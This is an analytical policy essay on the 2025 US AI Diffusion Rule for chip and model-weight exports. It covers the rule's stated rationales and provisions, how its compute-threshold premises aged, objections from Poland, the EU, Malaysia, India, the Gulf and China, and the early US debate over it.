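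Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the policy after leaving office. *Nvidia has done just fine* (Combs, 2025) reports the argument he made at a Johns Hopkins symposium in April 2025. If computing power is so fundamental to AI, and the US and its allies have such an advantage in it, Buchanan said, "then we should be careful where we send this." His argument is compatible with any of the three rationales because it doesn't depend on whether the reason for care is danger or advantage.

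Buchanan was more specific in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded late in 2025, though he was talking about chip controls on China in general. He argued that those controls made sense without any assumption about human-level AI, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He said the best defence of a lead in computing power was that it "buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets no credit for the lead. BIS had wanted time for safety measures, but when Buchanan went on to describe the competition with China, he named building the best models, winning the global market, and getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI.

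A forecast of very rapid progress can support both fear of the technology and a determination to get it first. In *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast from the day the rule was released, Gregory Allen of CSIS described the expectation that AI would outdo Nobel laureates in most fields of science by 2027, and he read the policy as a bid to reach that point before China. Sullivan had been less certain in public, telling officers in October 2024 that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possible speeds of progress while protecting both the American people and the country's advantage in innovation.

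### The provisions beside the reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the rule, so its provisions are a better guide than their statements to how much each reason mattered. For each provision, the table gives the rationale that seems to explain it best and the strongest case for a different reading.

| Provision | Best explanation | Strongest other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for weights | Frontier risk and denial | Lead: weights are valuable American trade secrets |
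| Exemption for published weights | Established export practice | Frontier risk: no published model was yet over the threshold |
| Company ceilings a generation behind the frontier | Lead | Frontier risk: a year to study each generation |
| Half of an American company's chips in the US | Lead | Denial: chips and weights are safer from theft in the US |
| Choice of tier-one countries | Denial and lead | Frontier risk: close partners are easier to work with on safety |
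| No safety tests for developers | Lead | Frontier risk: other US measures dealt with testing |

### Locking up some weights and exempting others

The security standards are good evidence that BIS worried about theft by anyone. A limit that stops anyone from copying out a full set of weights within six months works equally well against a Chinese intelligence officer, a criminal gang and a disgruntled employee. But BIS aimed the checks on owners and staff mostly at links to tier three. That is reasonable if hostile governments are the most capable thieves, but it makes the checks primarily a denial measure.

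The threshold fits the stated danger less well. BIS controlled only models trained with 10^26 or more operations, and its main example of the danger was a model trained on chemical or biological data. Specialised models of that kind are much smaller. ESM3, a large protein model of 2024, took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. There was a precedent for a lower threshold, because Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS did not include one in the rule, so the control covered very large general-purpose models but not the specialised models most likely to fit its own example.

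The exemption for published weights is even harder to reconcile with the preamble. BIS wanted to control closed weights partly because a thief could remove their safeguards, but anyone who downloads a published model can do the same. The NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had explained this in the background to the 2024 report that BIS cited for the exemption.

BIS argued that the exemption released nothing the control would otherwise have caught, since no known published model had passed the threshold. It added that published models let small groups work on safety, cyber defence and translation, and let outsiders examine the risks. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now" and promised to keep watching. It also generally exempted published technology. American courts had treated encryption code as protected speech in the 1990s, so a ban on publishing weights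 would probably have been challenged in court, although BIS did not give that as a reason.

This defends the exemption as of January 2025. But a developer could later have published, without a licence, a model trained with 10^27 operations. BIS even added a clause stating that the conditions for validated companies did not prevent intentional publication. Once such a model was published, the control would also stop covering closed models that were no better, because nobody would bother to steal one when they could download an equally good model. This reasoning about theft is sound, but oddly, if someone published a model that could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen, BIS would have loosened its control on closed models with the same ability. The goal of denying advanced models to China does not explain the exemption any better, since Chinese companies can also download published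 weights. Axios reported that groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the rule, wanted export controls to take account of open models as well.

### A year behind

BIS said holding nationally validated companies a generation behind the frontier would reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation". The frontier-risk reading is quite persuasive here. A new generation of models might turn out to be good at designing pathogens. If only a few developers could train at that scale in the first year, they and their governments would have a year to discover the problem and work on safeguards before many others could train similar models.

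But someone has to use the year, and BIS assigned no one to do so. The ceiling rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, on dates BIS set in advance, regardless of what anyone might learn about the models. BIS and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense would review the allocations for later years annually, so they could have responded to bad news eventually. But BIS based the schedule for the first three years on a forecast of how large frontier clusters would be.

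The waiting period also applied only outside tier one. A French or Japanese company could build at the frontier immediately, without having to test the models it trained. A vetted Indian company had to wait even if it met every security condition, which would have left it about as far behind the frontier as Sullivan thought China was.

Defenders of the ceilings can argue, as supporters of control did in 2024, that having fewer competitors leaves more room for caution. But that depends on the leaders using the room, and BIS did nothing to make them. The ceilings would more reliably have kept the leaders ahead, at least while buyers had no other supplier. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking on a Lawfare podcast, thought the administration was relying on that lack of alternatives, because the chip supply chain was so narrow that other countries would find it very hard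 to build around it.

### Half the chips at home

American companies with universal status had to keep at least 50 per cent of their computing power in the United States, which limited them in allied countries too. A company that used its full allowance in tier two could place only a quarter of its computing power in the 18 partner countries combined. BIS described this limit in the preamble but did not explain the reason for it.

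The best security argument for the floor is elsewhere in the preamble. BIS wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. American police can protect a site in Texas, and the US government can be sure that no foreign government will seize it. But other parts of the rule let a British company own any number of chips in Britain and none in the US. This undercuts the argument, because if chips in Britain are too exposed to theft, it should not matter who owns them.

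The floor also bound only companies that held universal status. Nothing in the regulation stopped an American company that never applied for that status from using the ordinary tier-one exception to put all its chips in Norway or Japan. This large gap would be strange in a safety measure, but it makes sense if the floor was a condition of a privilege. A cloud company could expand in tier two with a single approval, provided that it kept most of its business in America and close partner countries. This reading matches Sullivan's remarks about off-shoring and the White House's phrase about training at home.

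There is still a frontier-risk argument for the floor. If AI becomes dangerous, it may help to have the largest clusters where one capable government can inspect them, regulate them or shut them down. Someone who believed that would want frontier training concentrated in the US for reasons unrelated to market share, and would also want the US to have rules for the companies doing the training.

### Who counted as a partner

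Neither of the criteria for tier one concerned a country's ability to handle AI risks. One was whether the country had measures against diversion, which tests whether it can keep the technology from those meant to be denied it. The other was whether it had a suitable "ecosystem", which BIS described in two ways. In the part of the preamble on chips, it meant firms that would advance common security and foreign-policy interests. In the part on model weights, it meant firms that would use AI for activities with significant economic benefits.

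Those are different qualities in a partner, since a country could have a flourishing AI industry and a foreign policy that Washington dislikes. BIS did not publish scores or say how any country had failed, so readers cannot tell from the rule why Spain passed and Portugal did not, even though the EU's export-control regulation applies to both.

A test of AI safety would have produced a different list. BIS put Singapore and Kenya in tier two, although both were founding members of the network of safety institutes that Raimondo addressed in November 2024, and it put Norway and New Zealand in tier one, although neither was a member. Membership does not prove that a government can manage a dangerous model, and an institute that evaluates models does little to stop smugglers. Singapore is also a major trading hub, which gives exporters good reason to worry about where chips go next, but that concern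 is about diversion, not AI safety. BIS's published criteria did not include cooperation on testing, even though the Commerce Department had gathered the network's members for that purpose only two months before the rule.

### What developers had to do at home

BIS did not require American or allied developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they trained, sold or published it. It relied on the safeguards they already used, noting in the preamble that leading developers "typically" build in protections against helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Leaving API access unrestricted is sensible if the developer screens requests well, but BIS did not require screening.

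BIS could have asked applicants for universal status to evaluate their models and report the results. The obvious defence for not doing so is legal, since BIS writes export rules and a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there exports nothing. That defence has limits, because BIS used universal status to impose conditions well beyond the movement of chips. It asked applicants about their human rights record and specified where their buildings could have windows. The companies most likely to want universal status were large American cloud providers, some of which train frontier models themselves.

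Other measures covered some of this. Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. The AI Safety Institute also tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. So when BIS wrote the rule, the export controls had a domestic counterpart, but it was weak because the order required reports without giving officials the power to stop a release.

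President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. BIS never finalised its reporting regulation. The outgoing officials cannot have been surprised, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. They could not have protected it, but they knew that a new administration might keep the chip controls and drop the reporting duties, and the rule contained no fallback if that happened. In his last week in office, Biden also issued an order on 14 January on leasing federal sites for AI data centres, which served the aim of building at home.

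Federal oversight of developers was still voluntary in 2026. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, in August the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it did not plan to publish and which apparently left out open-weight models.

### How the premises aged

BIS predicted that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. The timing was about right. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This precaution doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, but it suggests that the preamble's concerns about misuse had some basis.

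Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took four to five times the threshold of 10^26 operations to train, which would have put its weights under the control within weeks of the rule's publication. Most leading developers no longer disclose their training totals, so any list of models above the threshold depends on outside estimates, but the flagship models of late 2026 are almost certainly well past it. After the federal measures based on the threshold had ended, California used the same number to define a frontier model in the AI transparency law it passed in September 2025.

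The count of training operations became a poor measure of a model's ability. BIS had called it a reasonable proxy and said that it would consider better ones. A few weeks before the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that competed with the leading closed models of 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 37 billion of its weights for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers then made large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which uses operations that do not count as training.

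BIS's other main premise was that open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. That remained true, but the gap shrank. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. The earlier estimate happens to match the delay that BIS built into its company ceilings. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones.

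This weakens the weights control under each of the three rationales. A malicious user who cannot steal a closed model need only wait a few months for a published one of similar ability. China has trained such models itself. A company in Jakarta that could not get the weights of an American model can download Chinese ones, which is the opposite of the rule's aim of having other countries build on American technology. Tech Brew suggested that, after a commotion over the Chinese models, the Trump administration left open weights out of its framework because it wanted more American ones.

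In the rule's defense, a few months could still matter if the newest models are the dangerous ones, and BIS had reserved the right to revisit the exemption. But tightening it would not have stopped Chinese developers from publishing their own weights, unless BIS could have cut off the chips they trained on.

### Reading motive from the text

Outside analysts mostly read the rule as a compromise. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as an attempt to balance control, leverage and the promotion of American products, much the same aims that had divided officials in 2024. Winter-Levy wrote that the rule was meant to set the export and security terms for the whole market in the most powerful AI systems. Both descriptions are compatible with concern about AI's dangers, but neither presents it as the rule's main purpose.

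The official documents are poor evidence of how much each reason mattered to the people who wrote them. BIS has to connect its rules to the Export Control Reform Act, so it may have included the passages about leadership mainly because its lawyers needed them. The White House made its case a week before Trump took office, while Sullivan was telling reporters that the matter "shouldn't be a partisan issue at all". Its talk of American rails may have been meant to persuade the incoming administration to keep the policy. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies also worked on the rule, and they may have supported the same clause for different reasons.

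Motives also overlap. An official who feared advanced AI and trusted American companies and agencies more than any others would have wanted the US to stay ahead for that reason. The 50 per cent floor would look the same whether it was written by that official or by one who cared only about American industry.

Removing each reason in turn shows which provisions depended on it. Without the fear of misuse by terrorists and criminals, most of the rule could stand, because hostile governments are reason enough to guard model weights. That doesn't prove the fear was insincere. Without the concern about China and the other embargoed countries, tier three would go, and so would most of the vetting of owners, staff and suppliers. If BIS had not cared about an American lead, it would have had little reason to make American companies keep half their chips in the United States, or to hold a fully vetted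 Indian company a generation behind an unvetted French one.

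## Objections from governments in the second and third tiers

Companies had four months after the rule's publication to comply, and foreign governments used that time to lobby. The angriest were mostly close American allies. Poland and the Baltic states wanted to be in a higher tier. Malaysia and India stood to lose investment in data centres, and some Indian analysts also disliked depending on Washington's goodwill. China accused the US of breaking world trade rules. Moving Poland to tier one would have resolved its complaint, but a higher tier would not have satisfied a government that objected to needing American permission at all.

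### Poland's place on the list

Poland had reason to expect a place in the first tier. It ranked first among allied buyers of American arms by contract size in 2022–23, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), and it had ordered 32 F-35 fighters. Poland could fairly ask why the United States trusted it with stealth aircraft but would not let it buy as many AI chips as Spain. Private companies can resell chips or rent them out, whereas an air force keeps its jets under guard, but that difference applies to Spain as much as to Poland.

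On 15 January 2025 Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and told reporters that Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it. President Andrzej Duda regretted that Poland was in a "second basket" of countries that the US trusted less. Maciej Małecki, an opposition MP, asked the prime minister in a parliamentary question whether the government would act or passively accept Poland's marginalisation. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski (2025), replied on 16 February that Poland had ambitious plans and did not intend to be marginalised.

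In a second letter to parliament, dated 9 March, Standerski (2025) listed what the government had done. On 14 January, Polish officials told American embassy staff that being placed in tier two could make Poland less attractive to investors. The Americans could not say which factors had kept Poland out of tier one. The next day a deputy foreign minister met the US ambassador, and the American side promised further consultations. On 16 January, officials from three Polish ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Americans suggested that they might review Poland's position but gave no details. Gawkowski also raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit in February, according to a Reuters story reposted by Froggyweb.

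Nearly all of this effort went into changing Poland's rank. Under the rule, governments could already double their country's cap by assuring Washington that they would protect the chips. Standerski was answering an MP who had asked what the ministry was doing to get the higher cap and whether it had prepared any controls to show the Americans. He listed the meetings and a plan to submit comments by 15 May, but named no controls. Poland based its case on its loyalty, but one of the two criteria that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published for tier one concerned preventing the diversion of chips.

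The obvious American answer to the Polish complaint was the risk of diversion, but US officials never explained how that risk applied to Poland. CSIS suspected that the US unofficially favoured countries whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and noted that officials saw some partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. In a question that Standerski (2025) answered on 2 March, Krzysztof Szczucki, another Polish MP, asked whether Poland was being restricted because it had not passed a cybersecurity law excluding "high-risk vendors", by which Polish politicians usually mean Huawei. That would fit a rule that disfavoured Chinese equipment, but Germany was in tier one even though its mobile operators had until the end of 2026 to remove Huawei parts from the core of their 5G networks.

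Wójtowicz and Zaręba counted about 5,000 advanced GPUs in Poland, mainly in universities and research centres, which is a tenth of the cap. Since BIS counted only chips licensed from January 2025 towards the cap, Poland could have increased its stock about elevenfold by the end of 2027. Standerski admitted that the limit would not halt Polish AI that year or the next, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), though he expected a problem in the long term. In May, after Washington had announced the rescission, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* that the quota had been five times what Poland needed, and he called the whole affair "a storm in a teacup". He added that the existence of "categories and groups" was what had annoyed the Poles.

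Poland had plans that could have outgrown the cap. In November 2024 the government had announced an investment of 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) in AI, including a Polish language model. It also wanted to turn the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków into an "AI factory", the EU's term for a supercomputing centre that serves AI developers, and to do the same in Poznań. Standerski also worried about planning. Washington had set its limits up to 2027, but a new administration might change the country tiers entirely, which made it hard to commit public money to computers years ahead. Promotion to tier one would not have removed that uncertainty, because Washington could have changed the list again.

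### One European market in two tiers

The European Commission objected instead to the rule's division of the EU. On the day the White House released the rule, the commissioners for technology and trade criticized its limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). They argued that unlimited chip sales to the EU were in America's own economic and security interest, because the EU was an opportunity for the US, not a security risk.

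The EU's single market allows companies from any member state to set up in any other on equal terms. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a comment for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Hmaidi and Chang imagine a cloud company with customers in Austria, a tier-two country. The company might be tempted to put its data centre in Germany, where it would not need a permit.

The rule's headquarters test made the division even sharper, because an Austrian-owned company would have needed a licence even if it moved to Munich. Virkkunen told Standerski that such discrimination between member states was incompatible with the single market, and that she expected Washington to treat all 27 as tier one. She had already telephoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, to complain.

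The three Baltic foreign ministers made the same objection, without Poland, in the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. They warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market and of harm to their national AI industries, and offered to work with the Commission and Washington. The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025) reported the statement on 17 January. The day before, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, had called the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful" in a post quoted in AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025).

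Members of the European Parliament also raised concerns about the single market and scheduled a debate with the Commission for 11 February, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The Atlantic Council later judged the rule to be probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI.

The Commission's most concrete worry was about public supercomputers. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), five of the nine commissioned by the EU's joint programme were in tier-two countries (Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal), and three more were planned for Greece, Poland and Hungary, also in tier two. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the first AI factories. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business that he could not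 imagine why Germany would be exempt but not Luxembourg. The distinction was easy to miss, and Standerski's March letter mistakenly lists Luxembourg in tier one.

The rule posed little threat to the existing machines, because each of the five had fewer GPUs than the roughly 1,700 that a buyer could import every year without a licence. But in February, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a programme for four AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. With Nvidia B200s, one gigafactory would equal about 227,000 H100s, more than four times a tier-two country's cap. An operator in Poland or Portugal could have built one only as a validated company, with BIS's approval and under American inspection, neither of which an operator in France would have needed.

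The EU wanted a single remedy for all its members, but its governments also had their own interests. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from January to June, urged the Commission to negotiate for the whole EU while also asking Washington to move Poland to tier one. In March, Standerski said there was "a big chance" of that happening. The Commission collected written comments from governments and asked them to report their bilateral talks with the US, according to Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) of the news service MLex. Promoting Poland alone would still have left the single market split, with one fewer country in tier two.

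American officials gave Brussels no more explanation than they had given Warsaw. On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told members of the European Parliament that the US had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding to Donald Trump's*. One possible defence of the split is that EU countries share a regulation on dual-use exports but license and police them nationally. If some customs services are weaker than others, smugglers will look for the weakest. BIS could have made that argument, but it did not provide the country-by-country evidence needed to support it.

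The Europeans did take diversion seriously. In May 2025 the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) announced that EU members were adding AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export-control lists. The ministry linked this partly to the planned American limits and described it as a way to build transatlantic trust. The Trump administration had already announced the rescission, so the change could not move any country to a higher tier. Still, it came closer to meeting BIS's criteria than an appeal to the alliance did. In a trade deal that August, the EU agreed to security standards against leakage and promised to buy American chips, according to Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*.

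Portugal could rely on the Commission's argument, but Switzerland and Israel could not because they were outside the EU. CSIS links Switzerland's rank to its neutrality, but Ireland is also neutral and was in tier one. Israel's rank is harder to explain because Israel is one of the closest US military partners. The two countries had clashed in the 2000s over Israeli arms sales to China, but BIS did not mention this. Wójtowicz and Zaręba found the exclusion of both Switzerland and Israel from tier one questionable.

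### Malaysia and the data centres at risk

The rule threatened much larger projects in Malaysia than in Poland. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It expected the country to rank third in the world for data centres by 2026. Developers had designed nearly half of the 2027 capacity for Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. CSIS concluded that the rule would hit Malaysia harder than any other country.

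A data centre needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking. A full country cap of 49,900 H100s would therefore use about 75 megawatts. The table applies the same estimate to some of the plans CSIS describes.

| Plan | Power (megawatts) | H100s it could run | Equivalent number of country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips, 2027 | 1,700 | 1.1 million | 23 |
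| India: Reliance's campus at Jamnagar | 3,000 | 2 million | 40 |
| Brazil: Scala's "AI City" | 4,750 | 3.2 million | 63 |
| Indonesia: BDx's campus at Jatiluhur | 500 | 330,000 | 7 |
| UAE: G42's planned sites | 406 | 270,000 | 5 |

Developers announce more than they build, and some of these sites would have held other equipment, so actual demand for chips would have been lower. Validated companies could also have installed chips outside the caps. Even so, Malaysia could not have filled its new buildings with ordinary licences.

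According to CSIS, the delay alone could have been costly because developers borrow heavily to build and must repay their loans whether or not the racks are full. A Malaysian operator waiting for BIS to validate it would have been under pressure to lease its building to an American cloud company that already had universal status. The operator would have kept the building but lost control of the computing power inside it. American companies also faced a limit, since they could place no more than 7 per cent of their total AI computing power in any one tier-two country. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed that limit. Some of the demand would probably have moved to Australia, a tier-one country with about 3,000 megawatts of capacity planned.

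Washington's strongest reason for worrying about Malaysia was the amount of data-centre capacity ByteDance was renting there. TikTok's Chinese owner was on course to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's expected capacity. DayOne, formerly part of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026, much of it also for ByteDance. ByteDance could rent chips in Malaysia that it would have needed a licence to buy. The argument that chips might be diverted to China is therefore much more persuasive for Malaysia than for Poland. But it supports checks on tenants, which the rule already required of validated companies, rather than a national cap, which also limits Malaysian hospitals and banks. CSIS read the caps as an admission that Washington could not police every data centre and was instead reducing the number of spare chips that might reach China.

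Singapore had less to lose from an American cap on chips because electricity was already the tighter limit on its data centres. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when projections showed data centres using 12 per cent of the country's power by 2030. It has since allowed only modest growth. It allocated 80 megawatts to four new centres and in 2024 promised another 300 megawatts.

Supporters of the rule could reply that few countries were in Malaysia's position. Winter-Levy expected the rule to matter mainly to the few countries with both the ambition and the means to build large AI data centres. CSIS's figures support this, with only four tier-two countries planning more than 1,000 megawatts, against nine of the 18 partners in tier one. But even a few countries can have a very large population, and India, Indonesia and Brazil together have nearly two billion people. CSIS also objected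 that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is different from telling it that it was never going to win. Poland was nowhere near the cap but was still angered by it, which suggests that being forbidden to try did cause political harm.

### What the Gulf stood to gain

Unlike Poland and Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had already been under the 2023 licence requirement, so the rule loosened some of their controls. Its published terms would also have replaced the kind of bargaining that G42 had gone through. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clearer terms and thought it was well placed to get validated status.

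G42 had already met some of the hardest conditions. Its data-centre business, Khazna, planned 406 megawatts of near-term capacity, enough for about 270,000 H100s. That would have fitted under the 2027 national ceiling of 320,000, although newer chips do more computation per watt and could have pushed the same sites over it. After negotiating with Washington through 2023 and 2024, G42 might well have preferred a published limit of this size to another private deal.

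SemiAnalysis estimated that G42's longer-term plans across the Middle East totalled 5,000 megawatts, enough to run more than three million H100s. In Saudi Arabia, Google was considering 3,000 megawatts near the King Salman Energy Park. To keep a site of that size within 7 per cent of its computing power, Google would have needed about 43,000 megawatts of similar capacity worldwide. CSIS therefore listed the Gulf states both among those that might benefit and among those with the most to lose. The rule would have made it easier for them to become large customers but stopped them from becoming major centres for training AI models.

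### India, and dependence on permission

India's government reacted more quietly than Poland's. On 16 January, official sources said it was evaluating the rule, which could affect emerging technologies in the country, according to PTI's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). The electronics ministry's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, initially aimed for only 10,000 GPUs, so the cap would not affect it, as Mathew (2025) noted in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*. At the end of January, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a larger figure of about 18,700, which was still well below the cap.

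Private plans were much bigger. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, wanted to spend $20–30 billion on the Jamnagar campus and fill it with Nvidia's newest chips. CSIS ranked India second to Malaysia among the countries the rule would hurt, though it thought India's closer ties to American cloud companies would soften the effect. An Indian company could also apply for national status. The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, calculated in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) that the 2027 ceiling for such a company would in theory allow a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which it put at 100,000 H100s. India could therefore have had more than 50,000 chips, but only if BIS approved the company.

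Like Poland, India wanted a higher rank, but it could offer lower tariffs in return. In talks on a bilateral trade agreement, it prepared to ask for easier access to AI, semiconductors and other technologies, on terms like those of Australia, Britain and Japan, according to Digital Watch's *India seeks tech parity and trade concessions in US pact talks*. The United States wanted India to cut tariffs on cars, wines and farm goods.

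India could also argue that the rule's caps on its data centres conflicted with another US policy. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had launched a technology partnership called TRUST, which aimed in part to build American AI infrastructure in India. After a meeting of officials, companies and experts from both countries on 10 April, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported the predominant Indian view that the rule would hinder both this goal and the development of AI models in India.

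Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* raised a further objection. It welcomed the repeal as good for India's "strategic autonomy", even though it judged that Indian companies could have obtained all the chips they needed under the rule. In its view, the rule would have influenced where capital and talent went. An investor choosing between Mumbai and Sydney would have had to consider that Washington could change India's allowance, however generous it was at the time.

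Europeans also talked about dependence, though mostly outside government. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that tier-two countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. Hoos hoped the rule would push the EU to pursue technological sovereignty much more aggressively. Philippe Notton, who runs the European chip designer SiPearl, called the controls "very good news" for the European chip industry, which would gain from a move away from Nvidia. The Commission, by contrast, said publicly that it wanted to buy American chips without limits, which would have made European companies more dependent on American suppliers.

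CSIS expected the resentment to matter more over time. It doubted that tier-two countries would turn to China for chips, since Huawei was one or two generations behind and could not make enough. It thought they might instead work together on modest chips of their own. Chips good enough for most of their own uses, even if worse than Nvidia's, would reduce the damage if the US refused to supply them.

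### China's objection

Most of the allied governments wanted the US to apply its ranking differently, but China's commerce ministry rejected the restrictions altogether. De La Feld (2025) reports in *Brussels addresses Trump* that the ministry accused the US of a "flagrant violation" of international trade rules. China Daily (2025) covered the ministry's response under a headline stating that China "firmly opposes" the restrictions.

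China had already made this argument in a December 2022 complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the first general chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid members to restrict exports or to treat some members better than others, with an exception for essential security interests. The US maintains that each country decides for itself when that exception applies. If so, the tiers were lawful however arbitrary they looked. Otherwise, Poland or India could have made much the same complaint as China, since both are WTO members and had worse access than Spain. The Commission did not mention trade law in its January statement. An ally that wanted to move up a tier had little reason to attack the tier system, especially alongside China, which the system targeted.

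The rule's main effect on China was to limit its companies' access to chips in other countries, such as the ones ByteDance could rent in Malaysia. Direct sales to China changed little because BIS already presumed it would deny them. Beijing was therefore defending a commercial interest as well as a legal principle. Hmaidi and Chang thought America's allies shared the aim of limiting China's military build-up, but that few accepted Washington's claim to "AI hegemony". They also thought other countries would have to follow American rules until someone else could supply high-end chips.

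### The dangers of AI

Poland, the Baltic states and the European Commission objected to the rule at length, but none of them disputed its underlying claims that advanced models could help terrorists and that model weights needed protection. India's negotiators concentrated on access to chips, and Beijing objected on trade grounds.

Many governments had accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous before the rule existed. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Israel and China. The EU had also passed its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS used for weights. The Commission's silence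 about these risks is therefore poor evidence that it doubted them.

The governments' silence on the safety science is also weak evidence that they accepted the caps. A government could believe that a model might help someone make a pathogen and still see no reason to let Spain, but not Portugal, buy unlimited chips. The governments also had tactical reasons not to raise the subject. A minister asking to move up to the first tier gains little by disputing the science. Polish and Baltic officials had mostly heard the rule described as a measure against China, so they responded to arguments about trust and chip diversion.

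Two officials opposed the rule on AI safety grounds. In his February letter, Standerski argued that the limits made no sense given that Poland's national cybersecurity institute had set up an AI safety centre, whose experts had attended an international AI safety meeting in San Francisco. Virkkunen told Raimondo that restricting chips to so many EU members would make it harder to build safe and trustworthy AI in Europe.

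## The dispute in the United States and the rescission of May 2025

The American dispute over the rule was mainly about how the United States should keep its lead in AI, since hardly anyone wanted to give it up. Supporters expected the rule to slow China down and keep the largest data centres in the United States. Opponents expected it to send customers to Chinese suppliers. Whether they were right depended largely on whether China could make enough good chips to replace the ones Washington withheld.

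### The case for the rule

On 2 January 2025, before BIS had published the rule, John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, who led the House Select Committee on China, urged Gina Raimondo to go ahead with it. They wrote that Chinese companies were getting around the existing controls through foreign subsidiaries and rented cloud computing. They also saw a chance to pry countries "out of Beijing's orbit". They wanted to refuse advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base, and closed model weights to any country that hosted Huawei's cloud. Their main aim was to deny China the technology, though they also wanted the most sophisticated models to continue to be trained in the United States. They did not mention terrorists or careless developers.

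Four days later Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger argued for similar measures in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Amodei runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields of science, and that the first nations to build it would gain a strategic advantage. They wrote that countries China might use to get round the controls should receive chips only for data centres that met verifiable security standards and came with a promise not to help Chinese AI, and that the largest data centres should stay in the US and its closest partners.

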